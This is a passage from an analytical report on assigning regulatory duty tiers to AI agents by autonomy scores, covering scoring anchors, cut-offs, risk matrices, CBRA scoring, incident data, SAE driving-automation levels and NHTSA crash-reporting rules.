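A regulator who wants to keep a numerical index can use fixed anchors, which are values chosen in advance to count as 0 and 1. Suppose zero hours and zero dollars count as 0, while 8 hours or more and $10,000 or more count as 1. X then scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.55, whatever other agents are on the market. Companies can work out their own scores, and nobody gains by registering a decoy.

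Anchors keep the order stable when agents are added or removed, but the order can still be wrong. If the upper spending anchor were $6,000, Y would lead 0.75 to 0.67. Setting an anchor is therefore another way of setting a weight, and the regulator has to justify it the same way.

Letting the first options to arrive set the anchors would only hide the choice of anchors. Belton and Gear revised their method in 1985 so that the weights adjust whenever the highest score changes. Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process* that the revised method still allows reversals. In their example, B beats A by 67 to 63 if A was the first option in the group, but A beats B by 28 to 18 if B was first. The results differ because the weights start out equal for whichever option arrives first, which makes that option the anchor. Within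 each sequence, however, adding a third option does not change the order of A and B.

Setting the upper anchor involves a trade-off. The Digital Economy and Society Index keeps its anchors fixed from one edition to the next, and its anchor of 75 percent left plenty of room for more businesses to adopt AI. But it also meant that the leading country scored only 32 out of 100 on that indicator, which therefore had little effect on the ranking. A low anchor can give many countries the same score. On the Environmental Performance Index's measure of wetland loss, 45 countries have the maximum score, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

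Low anchors become a bigger problem as agents improve. If many agents came to work unsupervised for 40 hours, they would all get the same score for hours as X, which works for 8. Pretolani suggests a scoring curve that keeps rising toward the maximum without reaching it. In his example of geothermal potential, a city at the old upper limit would score about 8.5 out of 10 instead of 10, which leaves room above it for Reykjavík, which has about twice as much potential, but the other cities' scores end up closer together.

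Eventually the regulator may have to reset the anchors, and then agents' tiers can change again. Suppose the top tier starts at 0.5, so X and Y are both in it. If the regulator raises the upper anchor for hours from 8 to 40, X falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and Y from 0.55 to 0.35. Both leave the top tier, and Y now ranks above X.

The regulator could prevent this by raising the weight on hours to five-sixths and lowering the cut-off to one-sixth. X and Y would keep their order and their tier, and the longer scale would affect only agents that work for more than eight hours. But if the regulator reset the anchors because eight unsupervised hours no longer seemed so dangerous, some agents ought to change tier. The law would then need to specify how often the regulator may reset the anchors and how much notice companies get.

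## Where the boundaries between tiers fall

Even with fixed anchors and weights, the regulator still has to decide at what index each set of duties begins. Wherever it sets a cut-off, a small difference in score can lead to a large difference in duties. With equal weights, the payments assistant scores 3.25, the research agent 3.00 and the coding agent 2.75. If the law requires approval before use at 3.00 and above, the research agent needs approval and the coding agent doesn't, although their scores differ by only 0.25. The payments assistant scores 0.25 higher than the research agent, but both need approval because both score at least 3.00.

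### When a duty is worth its cost

A regulator can justify a cut-off by the rule that a duty should apply when the harm it will probably prevent exceeds its cost. The cut-off is in the right place if most systems above it pass this test and most below it fail.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

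$$\text{expected loss} = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

$P(F)$ is the chance that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the chance that a failure causes harm when the level of automation is $A$, and $E[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of that harm. Human oversight mainly lowers $P(H \mid F, A)$, because people catch some failures before they take effect.

In their invented example, a lender's system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85 percent of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review of larger approvals, 15 percent cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The review prevents $1,050,000 in losses and costs $100,000, so it passes the test.

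The result depends heavily on the other two terms. The review stops 2.1 percent of decisions from causing harm (0.03 × 0.70) and costs $100 per decision, so it pays for itself only if a harmful failure costs more than about $4,760. It would not pay for itself in a system that handed out $50 vouchers with the same automation and failure rate, or in the lender's own system if that system failed less than about 0.29 percent of the time. An autonomy score can therefore justify a cut-off only if the duty tends to prevent more harm in systems that score higher.

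### Whether autonomy ratings predict incidents

Nobody appears to have shown that an autonomy rating given in advance predicts how often a deployed agent causes harm, let alone how much harm a duty would prevent. Many people still assume that autonomy ratings predict harm. Lassiter and Bent, for example, write that harmful behaviors become more likely as agents gain autonomy.

The most useful data come from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent itself took the action.

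| Autonomy during the event | Records | Share with real harm | Adjusted share (all 487 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 45% |

The unadjusted shares rise steeply, but the catalog mixes real incidents with flaws that security researchers found or demonstrated, which almost never harmed anybody. These flaws make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Most of the rise disappeared when Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of records. The adjusted figures are also uncertain, because the catalog has very few real incidents involving agents that needed approval.

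The catalog also can't show how often agents cause harm, because it doesn't include the number of agents in use. It lists 32 harmful events for fully autonomous agents and 7 for assistants. If people were using ten times as many fully autonomous agents as assistants, assistants would have the higher rate of harmful events. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say their data don't establish an effect of autonomy. They also assigned the autonomy levels after the events, whereas a regulator has to rate an agent beforehand. Their sources gave too little detail about authority and reversibility to test whether those properties predict harm better than autonomy does.

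Larger collections of incidents have the same gap, because a collection of any size can't show how many systems at each level of autonomy ran without an incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into low and high autonomy to compare how things went wrong, but draws no conclusion from the counts because they reflect which failures became public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) grades 1,901 AI incidents by whether a person could review or stop the harmful act.

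Single disasters don't help much either, because one loss doesn't show how likely it was. Srivastava and Sah nevertheless infer a 98 percent chance of failure when they apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update.

Autonomy may still matter a lot, because a person who never sees an action can't stop it. Srivastava and Sah leave testing this link to future work, which they say would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation, along with expert ratings, recorded losses and the number of deployments. Researchers have already collected enough incidents, but the number of deployments is much harder to get.

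### Cox's conditions for a risk matrix

Without such data, many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a color, usually green, yellow or red, that determines what the organization does about the risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when the colors agree with the size of the risk, defined as probability times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

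- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and severity can't move a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent coloring: equal risks get the same color. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk are curved and the edges of cells are straight, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Only one coloring of a three-by-three grid with three colors meets all three conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

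Even that grid puts some risks in the wrong order. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and the cells divide them into thirds, a risk with probability 0.9 and severity 0.3 is green, while one with 0.4 for both is yellow, even though multiplying probability by severity gives 0.27 for the green risk and 0.16 for the yellow one. The worst possible harm is also green as long as its probability is below one-third, which few regulators would accept. They could make the bottom row thinner or give disasters extra weight in the definition of risk, but then they would have to work out the coloring again.

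Many published risk matrices don't meet the basic conditions. *Risk management*, a JPT article for petroleum engineers, found that most of the papers it examined had matrices in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox also found that ratings can do worse than chance when severity tends to fall as probability rises. This can happen even in a two-by-two grid in which a probability or severity score above 0.5 counts as high, and a risk is rated "high" if both scores are high, "low" if neither is, and "medium" otherwise.

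| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

In each row, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every "low" risk is larger than every "medium" one. A regulator who used the ratings to pick the larger of a "low" and a "medium" risk would therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

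AI agents could easily fall into a similar pattern. If developers and users limit autonomy where a mistake would be serious, a grid of autonomy against severity will have many agents with high autonomy and low severity, or the reverse, and few that are high on both. Such a grid could still be useful, but the regulator would have to check how autonomy and severity vary together before attaching duties to its cells.

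### Multiplying four scores in CBRA

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses multiplication to sort AI systems into three tiers. The Alliance, an industry group, wrote it for companies deciding how many of its roughly 240 security controls a system requires.

$$\text{risk} = \text{criticality} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{permissions} \times \text{impact}$$

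Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Permissions cover what the system can read, change and run, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure.

The text on the Alliance's website leaves the scale unclear. It mentions a five-point scale, but its key has only three scores, from 1 for low to 3 for high. It describes the tiers in words and gives no numerical cut-offs. One example, an agent that can change access rules in live systems, has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the text gives the total as 48. No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, though scores from 1 to 4 can, such as 4, 3, 2 and 2.

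An outside summary, *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, does describe scores from 1 to 4, and it gives cut-offs for the tiers. If it is right, the 256 possible combinations divide like this:

| Tier | Total | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 6 | 31 | 12% |
| Medium | 7 to 24 | 105 | 41% |
| High | 25 or more | 120 | 47% |

The table shows how sensitive the upper boundary is, although real systems won't be spread evenly over the combinations. Lowering the start of the high tier from 25 to 24 would expand it from 120 combinations to 148, because 24 is the most common total, with 28 combinations. Raising the start to 27 would change nothing, because no four scores multiply to 25 or 26.

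Multiplying the four scores gives 16 both for a system that scores 4, 4, 1 and 1 and for one that scores 2 on everything. The first is vital to the company and acts entirely by itself, but has narrow access and can do little damage. The second is moderate in every respect. Adding one point for permissions raises the first to 32, in the high tier, and the second to 24, still in the medium tier. The Alliance warns that equal overall scores can hide very different risks and tells companies to keep the four separate scores. A rule that assigned duties by the overall score would go against that advice.

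The Alliance multiplies scores mainly because small improvements to guardrails or permissions can then lower the total a lot, which gives companies a list of things to fix. But the product ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, so companies also gain most by improving something already fairly safe. Cutting a score from 2 to 1 halves the total, while cutting one from 4 to 3 lowers it by only a quarter.

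*ACRS*, a similar score from the software vendor Gamut, gives a better reason for multiplying scores, which is that risk grows quickly when several factors are high at once. Srivastava and Sah's formula is also a product, but of probabilities and costs. A product of scores would match it only if the scores were proportional to those quantities. An impact of 4 would have to mean four times as much harm as an impact of 1, but the real range, from a minor error to a company-wide data leak, is probably far wider. The Alliance also defines impact as the harm that is plausible given the system's autonomy and permissions, so its score counts autonomy and permissions twice.

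Gamut's factors closely resemble the Alliance's, but it scores them from 1 to 3 and starts the high tier at 37. Only 5 of its 81 combinations reach that tier. A system with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2, which multiply to 36, is medium under Gamut's cut-offs and high under those in the outside summary. Neither set of cut-offs comes with an estimate of how much harm the duties would prevent.

### Incentives just above and below a line

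A developer whose system is just above a boundary has a strong reason to lower one score. Under the CBRA cut-offs, a system at 32 can leave the high tier by halving one factor. A system at 256 would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its total to leave that tier, so its developer gets no benefit under the tiers from a modest improvement. A system at 8 can triple its total without adding to its developer's duties.

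Regulators want some of these responses, such as removing permissions that an agent doesn't need. Others change only the paperwork: a developer might have assessors score the safest configuration, describe an automatic check as human approval, or split one agent into two that each score lower. Liu and colleagues' rule, which gives a group of agents the tier of its highest-scoring member, wouldn't prevent the split. Carmakers face a similar incentive at the line between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation.

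The World Bank's Doing Business index is a documented case of pressure on a composite score. It ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Before the 2018 edition, while the Bank was seeking more money from its member countries, Chinese officials repeatedly complained to its leaders about China's position, according to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Verdict recounts that senior Bank officials had staff look for ways to raise China's rank, such as counting Hong Kong and Macau as part of the country or scoring only its strongest city. These attempts failed, so staff altered data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China rose from 85th place to 78th. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* notes that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her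 role.

The case is about composite scores in general rather than tier boundaries, since no legal duty depended on ranking 78th. But the same methods would work just as well on agents, because scoring an agent in its safest configuration is much like scoring a country by its best city. The pressure also came through the managers of the people who calculated the scores, so a regulator can't look only for cheating by developers.

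### Audits, buffer zones and reassessment

Audits can correct altered scores, though often late. The World Bank published the 2018 edition of its Doing Business index in October 2017. It acknowledged reports of problems with the data almost three years later, in its *doing business data irregularities statement* (2020). Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* reports that an internal audit led the Bank to correct four countries' scores that December. The Bank ended the index in 2021.

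For AI agents, auditors could start with systems just below a boundary and check whether suspiciously many scores fall there. They would need to know what pattern to expect, because under the CBRA cut-offs a cluster at 24 could arise without cheating. The written reasons that the Alliance advises keeping for every score would help them, as would the records it demands to prove that the promised controls are in use.

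A buffer zone makes small scoring errors matter less. One kind is a middle tier between the lightest and heaviest duties, which Cox's betweenness condition supports. Another is a band around the cut-off in which an official examines each system individually. The band should be at least as wide as the usual scoring error. If two assessors differ by one point on one of four equally weighted properties, the average moves by 0.25. A band of 0.25 on either side of 3.00 would include the payments assistant, the research agent and the coding agent. Examining all three would be a lot of work for the official, but an index with that much error can't separate them.

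Scores also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) ties new scores to contract renewals and new integrations. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, guidance from a software security center at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends rating an agent's autonomy periodically and after significant changes. Periodic ratings matter because autonomy can rise while the software stays the same, for example when experienced users let a coding agent run without approvals. A developer could also make ten small changes, none significant on its own, so the regulator should compare each new version with the last fully assessed version.

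Cut-offs can produce some of the missing evidence. Srivastava and Sah suggest comparing systems just above a threshold for human review with systems just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their later incidents is probably due to the review. The comparison fails if developers have manipulated their scores to get below the threshold, because the groups would then differ in more than the review requirement.

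## How the driving-automation levels are defined

A carmaker places a feature at one of the six levels of driving automation by answering up to five yes-or-no questions about how the car and the person share the driving. The method uses no scores, weights or cut-offs. The questions come from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose current edition dates from 2021.

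Each level describes a feature, and one car can have features at several levels. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. At any moment, the car operates at the level of the feature in use. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a driving-simulator study, argues that this changing level matters more to everyday safety than a car's static SAE level. J3016 already assigns levels to features, so this criticism applies to people who give a whole car one number.

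### Five questions and six levels

"Driving" in J3016 means the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The questions run in this order:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed for a sustained period? If not, the car is at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only for a moment.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
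3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is Level 2, and the driver has to supervise constantly.
4. Does it also provide the fallback, by bringing the car to a safe stop when it can't continue? If it ever needs a person for this, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only in a limited operational design domain, such as certain roads, speeds or weather? If so, it is Level 4. If it can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could, it is Level 5.

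| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
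| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driving tasks pass to the system in a fixed order. A Level 3 feature does everything a Level 2 feature does and also does all the monitoring of the road. Each level from 1 to 4 dominates the one below it on the tasks automated, in the sense used for the three agents, so J3016 can rank the levels without weighting the tasks.

A "no" also ends the questioning, so strengths further down the list can't compensate for it. Some features remain Level 2 even though they brake to a stop when the driver stops supervising, which closely resembles a fallback. A Level 3 feature that can pull over by itself in most but not all situations remains Level 3. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 caused enough confusion that clarifying it was a main aim of the 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

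Choosing a destination isn't part of the driving task at any level, so even a Level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. Partly for this reason, SAE International uses the term "driving automation" instead of "autonomous", which suggests self-government. Designers who adapt the levels for AI agents are therefore using a scale that doesn't cover who sets the goals.

### What the number leaves out

A slow airport shuttle that follows one fenced route and a taxi that drives itself across a city are both Level 4. Each handles all the driving and its own fallback, but only within a limited domain. The size of the domain doesn't affect the level, whether it is a few hundred yards of track or several hundred square miles of streets.

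Differences in domain can even make the order of the levels misleading. SAE International points out that closed-course people movers have worked at Level 4 for decades, because nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. If domain size were scored separately, the people mover would score higher on fallback and the Level 3 feature higher on domain, so neither would outrank the other. J3016 ranks the people mover higher because it uses the domain only to separate Level 4 from Level 5.

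Even the line between Levels 4 and 5 depends only on whether the technology limits where or when a vehicle can drive, not on how much. A taxi that could drive anywhere except in snow would be Level 4, like the airport shuttle. A car that could drive on any road in North America but stayed in the United States for legal reasons could still be Level 5, because the restriction wouldn't come from the technology.

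SAE International acknowledges that the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role are separate axes, which J3016 "collapses" into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature therefore includes both the level and the domain, as SAE recommends. J3016 calls this pair a "usage specification".

### Design intent instead of measurement

SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests for determining a feature's level, so the level instead reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role it gave the user.

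Poor performance doesn't change the level. A Level 5 feature that can't handle a particular road doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver aboard is still Level 4, even though the driver watches it as they would a Level 2 feature. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over.

Because J3016 levels depend on what the manufacturer intends a feature to do, an unreliable Level 4 feature is still Level 4. This avoids a problem with the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed for AI agents, in which an unreliable agent could receive a lower autonomy level because it needs more help. The drawback is that outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's account of its intentions.

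The definitions don't allow a company to overstate a feature's level, but they may allow it to understate the level. A company can't correctly call a feature Level 4 if it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, because that makes it Level 3. But the table gives minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 feature may be able to do far more than steer and control speed. A company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by designing it for supervision and telling the driver to supervise.

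### SAE's own limits on the levels

SAE International calls the levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". J3016 imposes no requirements, so failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe or "non-compliant".

The numbers also don't rank systems by merit or technical sophistication, or set the order in which products should reach the market. The market has moved both up and down the levels. BMW, which used to offer a Level 3 system, now sells a lower-level assistant that allows hands-off driving at up to 130 kilometers per hour under the driver's supervision, at a fraction of the earlier system's cost, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026).

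The levels seem to be ordered by how much of the driving the system does, since the driving tasks pass to it in order, but this order need not match any other. SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names, which seems to understate the ordering.

There is some tension in SAE's position, though, because it lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among the levels' purposes. Legislators who use a level to decide which features a law covers are using it as SAE intended, yet that decision can have large consequences for a manufacturer. Legislators can use the levels to identify which features rely on a person to keep watch, but whether those features need more or less oversight depends on risk.

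### Whether risk rises with the level

At Level 2, safety depends on a driver supervising automation that rarely needs correction. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people do this badly and get worse at it as the automation improves. If a car stopped at only half of all stop signs, its driver would be ready to brake at every one, but after 999 correct stops in a row, hardly any driver would be ready for the car to run the next sign. A driver whose attention has drifted can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, and a car can go from driving normally to a fatal crash in less time.

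Improving a Level 2 system could increase the risk if its driver pays less attention as a result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1 percent of them, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. The manufacturer then reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 20 percent. Now one goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, although the system is still Level 2. The better software would have reduced the risk only if the driver had missed fewer than 10 percent of the mistakes.

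How far drivers' attention falls has to be measured, and Koopman argues only from general principles about how people supervise machines. The argument makes it plausible that better automation can be more dangerous, but it can't show when that happens.

Crash records don't fill the gap, because they don't show how often crashes happen per mile. In 2022, Koopman noted that American carmakers had to report some crashes involving automation, but the public data didn't include the miles driven, so nobody could reliably calculate crash rates. Catalogs of AI agent incidents similarly don't record how much the agents were used. Koopman also rejected claims that Level 2 had made driving safer, because many of them compared expensive new cars with a national fleet averaging 12 years old. The new cars had automatic emergency braking and better crash protection, either of which could explain the difference.

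At Level 3, the person may stop watching but has to take over when the system issues a takeover request. J3016 requires the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A European rule for automated lane keeping in slow traffic assumes that drivers will respond within 10 seconds, and the car must take reasonable action if they don't. In that time, a car covers about 83 meters at 30 kilometers per hour and about 360 meters at 130, so the same delay is much harder for the system to handle at the higher speed.

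Ten seconds may not be enough for an inattentive driver to take back control. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) suggests that a car might have to keep itself safe for 10 seconds, 30 seconds or sometimes longer while the driver returns to the task. He doesn't base these figures on a takeover experiment, and they concern advanced Level 2 systems, but a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film would face much the same difficulty.

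Koopman and SAE also disagree about what Level 3 asks of people. SAE International says that the user need not supervise but must notice evident failures that the system might miss, such as a broken suspension part, and respond without any request. A driver told only that they don't have to watch would therefore misunderstand their role. Koopman thinks that having to be ready to step in without notice amounts to monitoring, so he classifies J3016's Level 3 with the supervised systems.

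Level 4 removes the handover problem because the system must reach a safe stop without help, but it also removes the person who might have caught a mistake. In the invented example, if the improved system drove alone, one dangerous mistake would go uncaught every 10,000 miles, five times as many as with the relaxed driver. To match the result with the relaxed driver, a Level 4 system would have to make dangerous mistakes one-fifth as often as the improved system. But people can also cause crashes by taking over badly, which is why J3016 lets designers of Level 4 features block takeovers.

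Risk could therefore rise, fall or peak in the middle of the scale, depending on the software, the domain and the people involved. A peak around Levels 2 and 3 seems plausible for systems on similar roads, since both levels need a person, and people tend to relax when the automation is on. A comparison of crash rates across levels would have to use similar roads and cars and adjust for miles driven.

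### Koopman's case for Level 2+

Carmakers and commentators use "Level 2+" for features that do much more than an ordinary Level 2 system but still leave the driver responsible. J3016 rules out the term, along with fractions such as 2.5, but Koopman wants to define it as a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at an intersection or interchange, for example by turning left. Changing lanes on the same road would not qualify. Under this proposal, regulators would treat Level 2+ like Level 3.

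His reason is that supervising a turn is a different task from supervising cruise control. A driver waits for a gap in traffic before accelerating, but someone supervising the car may find out that it has misjudged the gap only once it has started to move.

The proposal also addresses manufacturers' control over the level assigned to their cars. Koopman argues that an advanced Level 2 system may be practically indistinguishable from a Level 4 robotaxi, with the difference "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". Where laws apply only from Level 3 up, a company can avoid them by keeping a person nominally in charge, which he calls the "Level 2 loophole". An inspector can check whether a car turns at intersections without knowing what the manufacturer intended.

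Koopman's line would still produce some hard cases. S&P Global Mobility reports that BMW's assistant changes lanes and recognizes traffic lights. Under Koopman's definition, lane changes alone leave a feature at Level 2, but his explanation mentions recognizing traffic lights as a sign of Level 2+. A legislator would have to decide which of the two to enact.

The best defence of J3016 is that each level gives the person one clear job. Someone in the driver's seat is a driver at Levels 0 to 2, on standby at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. A "Level 2.5" would leave them unsure whether they had to watch the road. Koopman's Level 2+ gives them the same job as Level 2, so on this view it doesn't need its own level.

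That defence works for J3016 as a vocabulary. Drivers, engineers and courts all need to know who was supposed to be watching the road, and they can tell from the label "Level 2". But J3016 assigns the role whether or not people can perform it, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. Koopman is concerned with how often that will happen, and a regulator deciding whether to require driver monitoring needs to know this too. Adding a capability test to the level would help because it would provide information that the level omits.

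In 2021, Koopman proposed a separate set of categories for talking to the public, based on the person's responsibilities. In "assistive" mode the human drives, in "supervised" mode the human watches, in "automated" mode the human can ignore the road but still looks after matters such as children's seat belts, and in "autonomous" mode the vehicle needs no human for safety. Road testing with a trained safety driver is a separate category, whereas under J3016 a prototype has the level its designers are aiming for.

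Koopman has offered to discuss Level 2+ with SAE's committee, and a new edition would be an obvious place for it. SAE has not published one, so its 2021 text remains current in 2026, as does the technically equivalent ISO standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). In *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards institute DIN lists a successor that was begun in August 2023 and is still only planned.

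## What happened when laws used the driving-automation levels

SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, but lawmakers have attached duties to them, mostly at the line between Levels 2 and 3. A person has to watch the road at Level 2, while the system does so at Level 3 and above. Several countries have drawn a similar line without using SAE's level numbers.

| Rule | Category it uses | What the category decides | Who assigns it |
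|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | SAE Level 2, or Levels 3 to 5 | Which crashes a company has to report | The company |
| California's testing rules | SAE Levels 3 to 5 | Whether road tests need a permit | The company, unless the state objects |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "Self-driving" | Authorization, responsibility for the driving, some advertising | The government |
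| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | Automated lane keeping, or driver assistance | What a system must do to win approval | An approval authority |
| EU regulation of 2022 | "Fully automated" | Approval for sale in limited numbers | An approval authority |
| German road traffic law | "Highly or fully automated", or "autonomous" | The driver's duties and the approvals needed | Federal and state authorities |
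| China's pilot program | Chinese Levels 3 and 4 | Entry to road trials | National ministries |

Under the American rules, the company that will bear the duty chooses the automation level. In the other countries, an official has to agree before a car may drive itself on public roads.

### The American crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling them, but NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation so it can look for defects early.

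The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines each level exactly as the 2021 edition of J3016 does. It groups Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems" and treats Level 2 separately. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
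| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | No report | Report the next month |
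| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The third amendment took effect in June 2025 and eased the reporting duties for both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. It extended the one-day deadline for reporting a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to begin its own follow-up. Companies also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if its most serious result was that a vehicle was towed. The order used to cover every crash involving an automated driving system,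 but it now exempts some minor ones. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of another vehicle bumping an automated car and causing less than $1,000 of damage.

The order's duties still differ much less from level to level than the levels might suggest. The most serious crashes must be reported by the same deadline whether the car was at Level 2 or Level 4. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the extra reports from Levels 3 to 5 on the grounds that those systems do all of the driving without a driver's involvement. That is a reason to expect a crash to reveal something about the system, which is the purpose of a reporting duty. It isn't evidence that those systems crash more, and NHTSA doesn't present it as such.

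The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to end Level 2 crash reporting, arguing that the driver has to pay attention and remain in control. It also argued that the reporting duty had outgrown its original purpose. More than a quarter of new cars in the 2021 model year had Level 2 features, and by 2025 roughly half of new cars were available with them. Companies have to screen every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it, and they already receive about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older reporting rule. The Alliance argued that a duty on that scale should go through the normal rulemaking process.

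NHTSA kept the Level 2 reporting duty because the reports had informed numerous investigations. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

### Crash counts without mileage

From July 2021 to June 2025, companies reported 1,493 separate crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before impact, according to *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026). NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year for Levels 3 to 5 and 3,704 for Level 2 over the next three years, not counting updates.

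The forecast of 5,425 reports for the higher levels includes 2,615 monthly reports of minor crashes, which Level 2 companies don't have to file, so the two forecasts don't show that higher levels crash more. NHTSA expects a larger number of the more urgent reports from Level 2 (3,704 against 2,810), even though a tow-away is grounds for one only at the higher levels.

Neither comparison gives a crash rate, because companies still don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. IIHS, an insurer-funded crash research group, has asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says that adding mileage would change the order's focus and burden. One report of a car that drove into a parked fire engine may be more useful for that purpose than a good estimate of the average crash rate. But without mileage, the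 order doesn't give regulators the data they would need to decide whether duties should rise with the level.

Mileage alone wouldn't make the records comparable with those of human drivers. In a study of Level 4 vehicles, IIHS (2026) discarded a quarter of the records it examined because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the rest as milder than the crashes people usually report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records. The third amendment's damage thresholds should help with this, though IIHS doubts that they match police practice.

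The counts are also weak evidence of who was at fault. In the crashes Wiacek examined, the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of those where the system was still on, and it was the one struck in 97 percent of the rear-end crashes. Even so, a car that stops where no human would can cause a rear-end crash, and NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to one.

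The Level 2 numbers have a different weakness, because a company has to report only the crashes it hears about. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some can't send the manufacturer data showing that they crashed or that the automation was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one learned of 90 and the other of 30, the first would look three times as dangerous.

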